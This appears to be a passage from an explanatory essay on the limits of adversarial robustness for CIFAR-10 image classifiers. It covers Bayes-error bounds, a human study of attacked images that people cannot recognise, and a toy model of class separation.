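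This ceiling applies only to classifiers that resemble existing ones, because both the standard error and the required uncertainty come from current models. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images could exceed it. Zhang and Evans judge an answer by the true label of the perturbed image, whereas RobustBench keeps the original label. Under their definition, a classifier with zero standard error is perfectly robust at any perturbation budget.

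*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, starts from the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can reach on unperturbed inputs. It is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class. An attack raises this minimum because it also affects inputs near the uncertain ones. With two Gaussian classes, for example, a Bayes error of 5% rises to a robust Bayes error of 25% if the attacker can shift inputs by just under one standard deviation.

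For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun estimate Bayes errors between 3.1% and 5.2%, and unavoidable errors under attack between 25.0% and 32.7%. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore be at most 67.3% to 75.0%, even at their small budget of 2/255. This estimate looks too pessimistic, because the best leaderboard model has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at four times that budget, and its accuracy at 2/255 can only be higher. The leaderboard result does not strictly contradict the estimate, since AutoAttack does not certify robustness. But the ceiling depends on a nonzero overlap between the classes, and we cannot tell from the distances between sampled images whether that overlap exists.

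### Attacked images that people cannot recognise

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the images that their best model mislabelled under AutoAttack. There were 2,629 of these among the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions, rated their confidence as low or high, and then classified the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

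The three people correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 correctly labeled 44%. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The others showed no clear object.

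| | All attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images therefore account for about 7.3 points of the model's 26.29% robust error. The remaining 19 points come from images that at least one judge recognised.

The human figures assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, but nobody checked this. If people mislabelled 2% of them, the estimate of 90.46% would fall to 89.0%. The study removed invalid images only if the model had mislabelled them. Some of the images that the model got right may also be invalid, and removing those would lower its accuracy of 79.49%. The attack also targeted the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human figures do not show how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool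 people.

The number of invalid images is uncertain too. All three people belonged to the team that built the model and had no extensive training for the task. More careful judges might recognise some of the 727. But four judges guessing at random among ten classes would give at least two correct answers for about 5% of images, so some unrecognisable images may have passed as valid. The human estimate is close to the plateau in the team's scaling law, but both figures are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much.

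### How separated classes can produce unrecognisable images

The distance measurements and the human study are compatible because they concern different images. Separation means that the attacker cannot turn a horse and a dog from the dataset into the same image. To confuse people, the attacker only has to make the horse look like a dog, even one unlike any dog in the dataset.

Suppose all horses are at 0 on a line, all dogs are at 10, and the attacker can move each image by at most 3. People see anything above 2 as a dog, including a horse moved to 3. A classifier with its boundary at 5 still labels that image a horse, which is correct under the benchmark's rule because the original label is kept. It also labels every attacked dog correctly, because the attacker cannot move a dog below 7. The robust Bayes error is therefore zero, even though people mislabel every horse moved to 3.

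A classifier with 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have to answer "horse" for some images that look like dogs. The distances between images allow this, but a network that relies on the same features as people would get those images wrong.

The conclusion changes if some real dogs lie closer to the horses, say at 4, and make up 1% of all images. The attacker can then move them and an equal number of horses to the same point, and the robust Bayes error becomes 1%. So invalid images alone do not prove that errors are unavoidable. For the robust Bayes error to be 7.3% with two classes, the attacker would have to be able to pair 7.3% of all images with another 7.3% from the opposite class. The CIFAR-10 sample contains no such pairs, but a sample of this size could easily miss them in 3,072 dimensions.

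Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a mix of horse and dog after the ten-step attack used in adversarial training. The network is still trained to label it "horse". They suggest removing such images from training as well as from the benchmark, but they give only this one example, so it is unclear how common the problem is.
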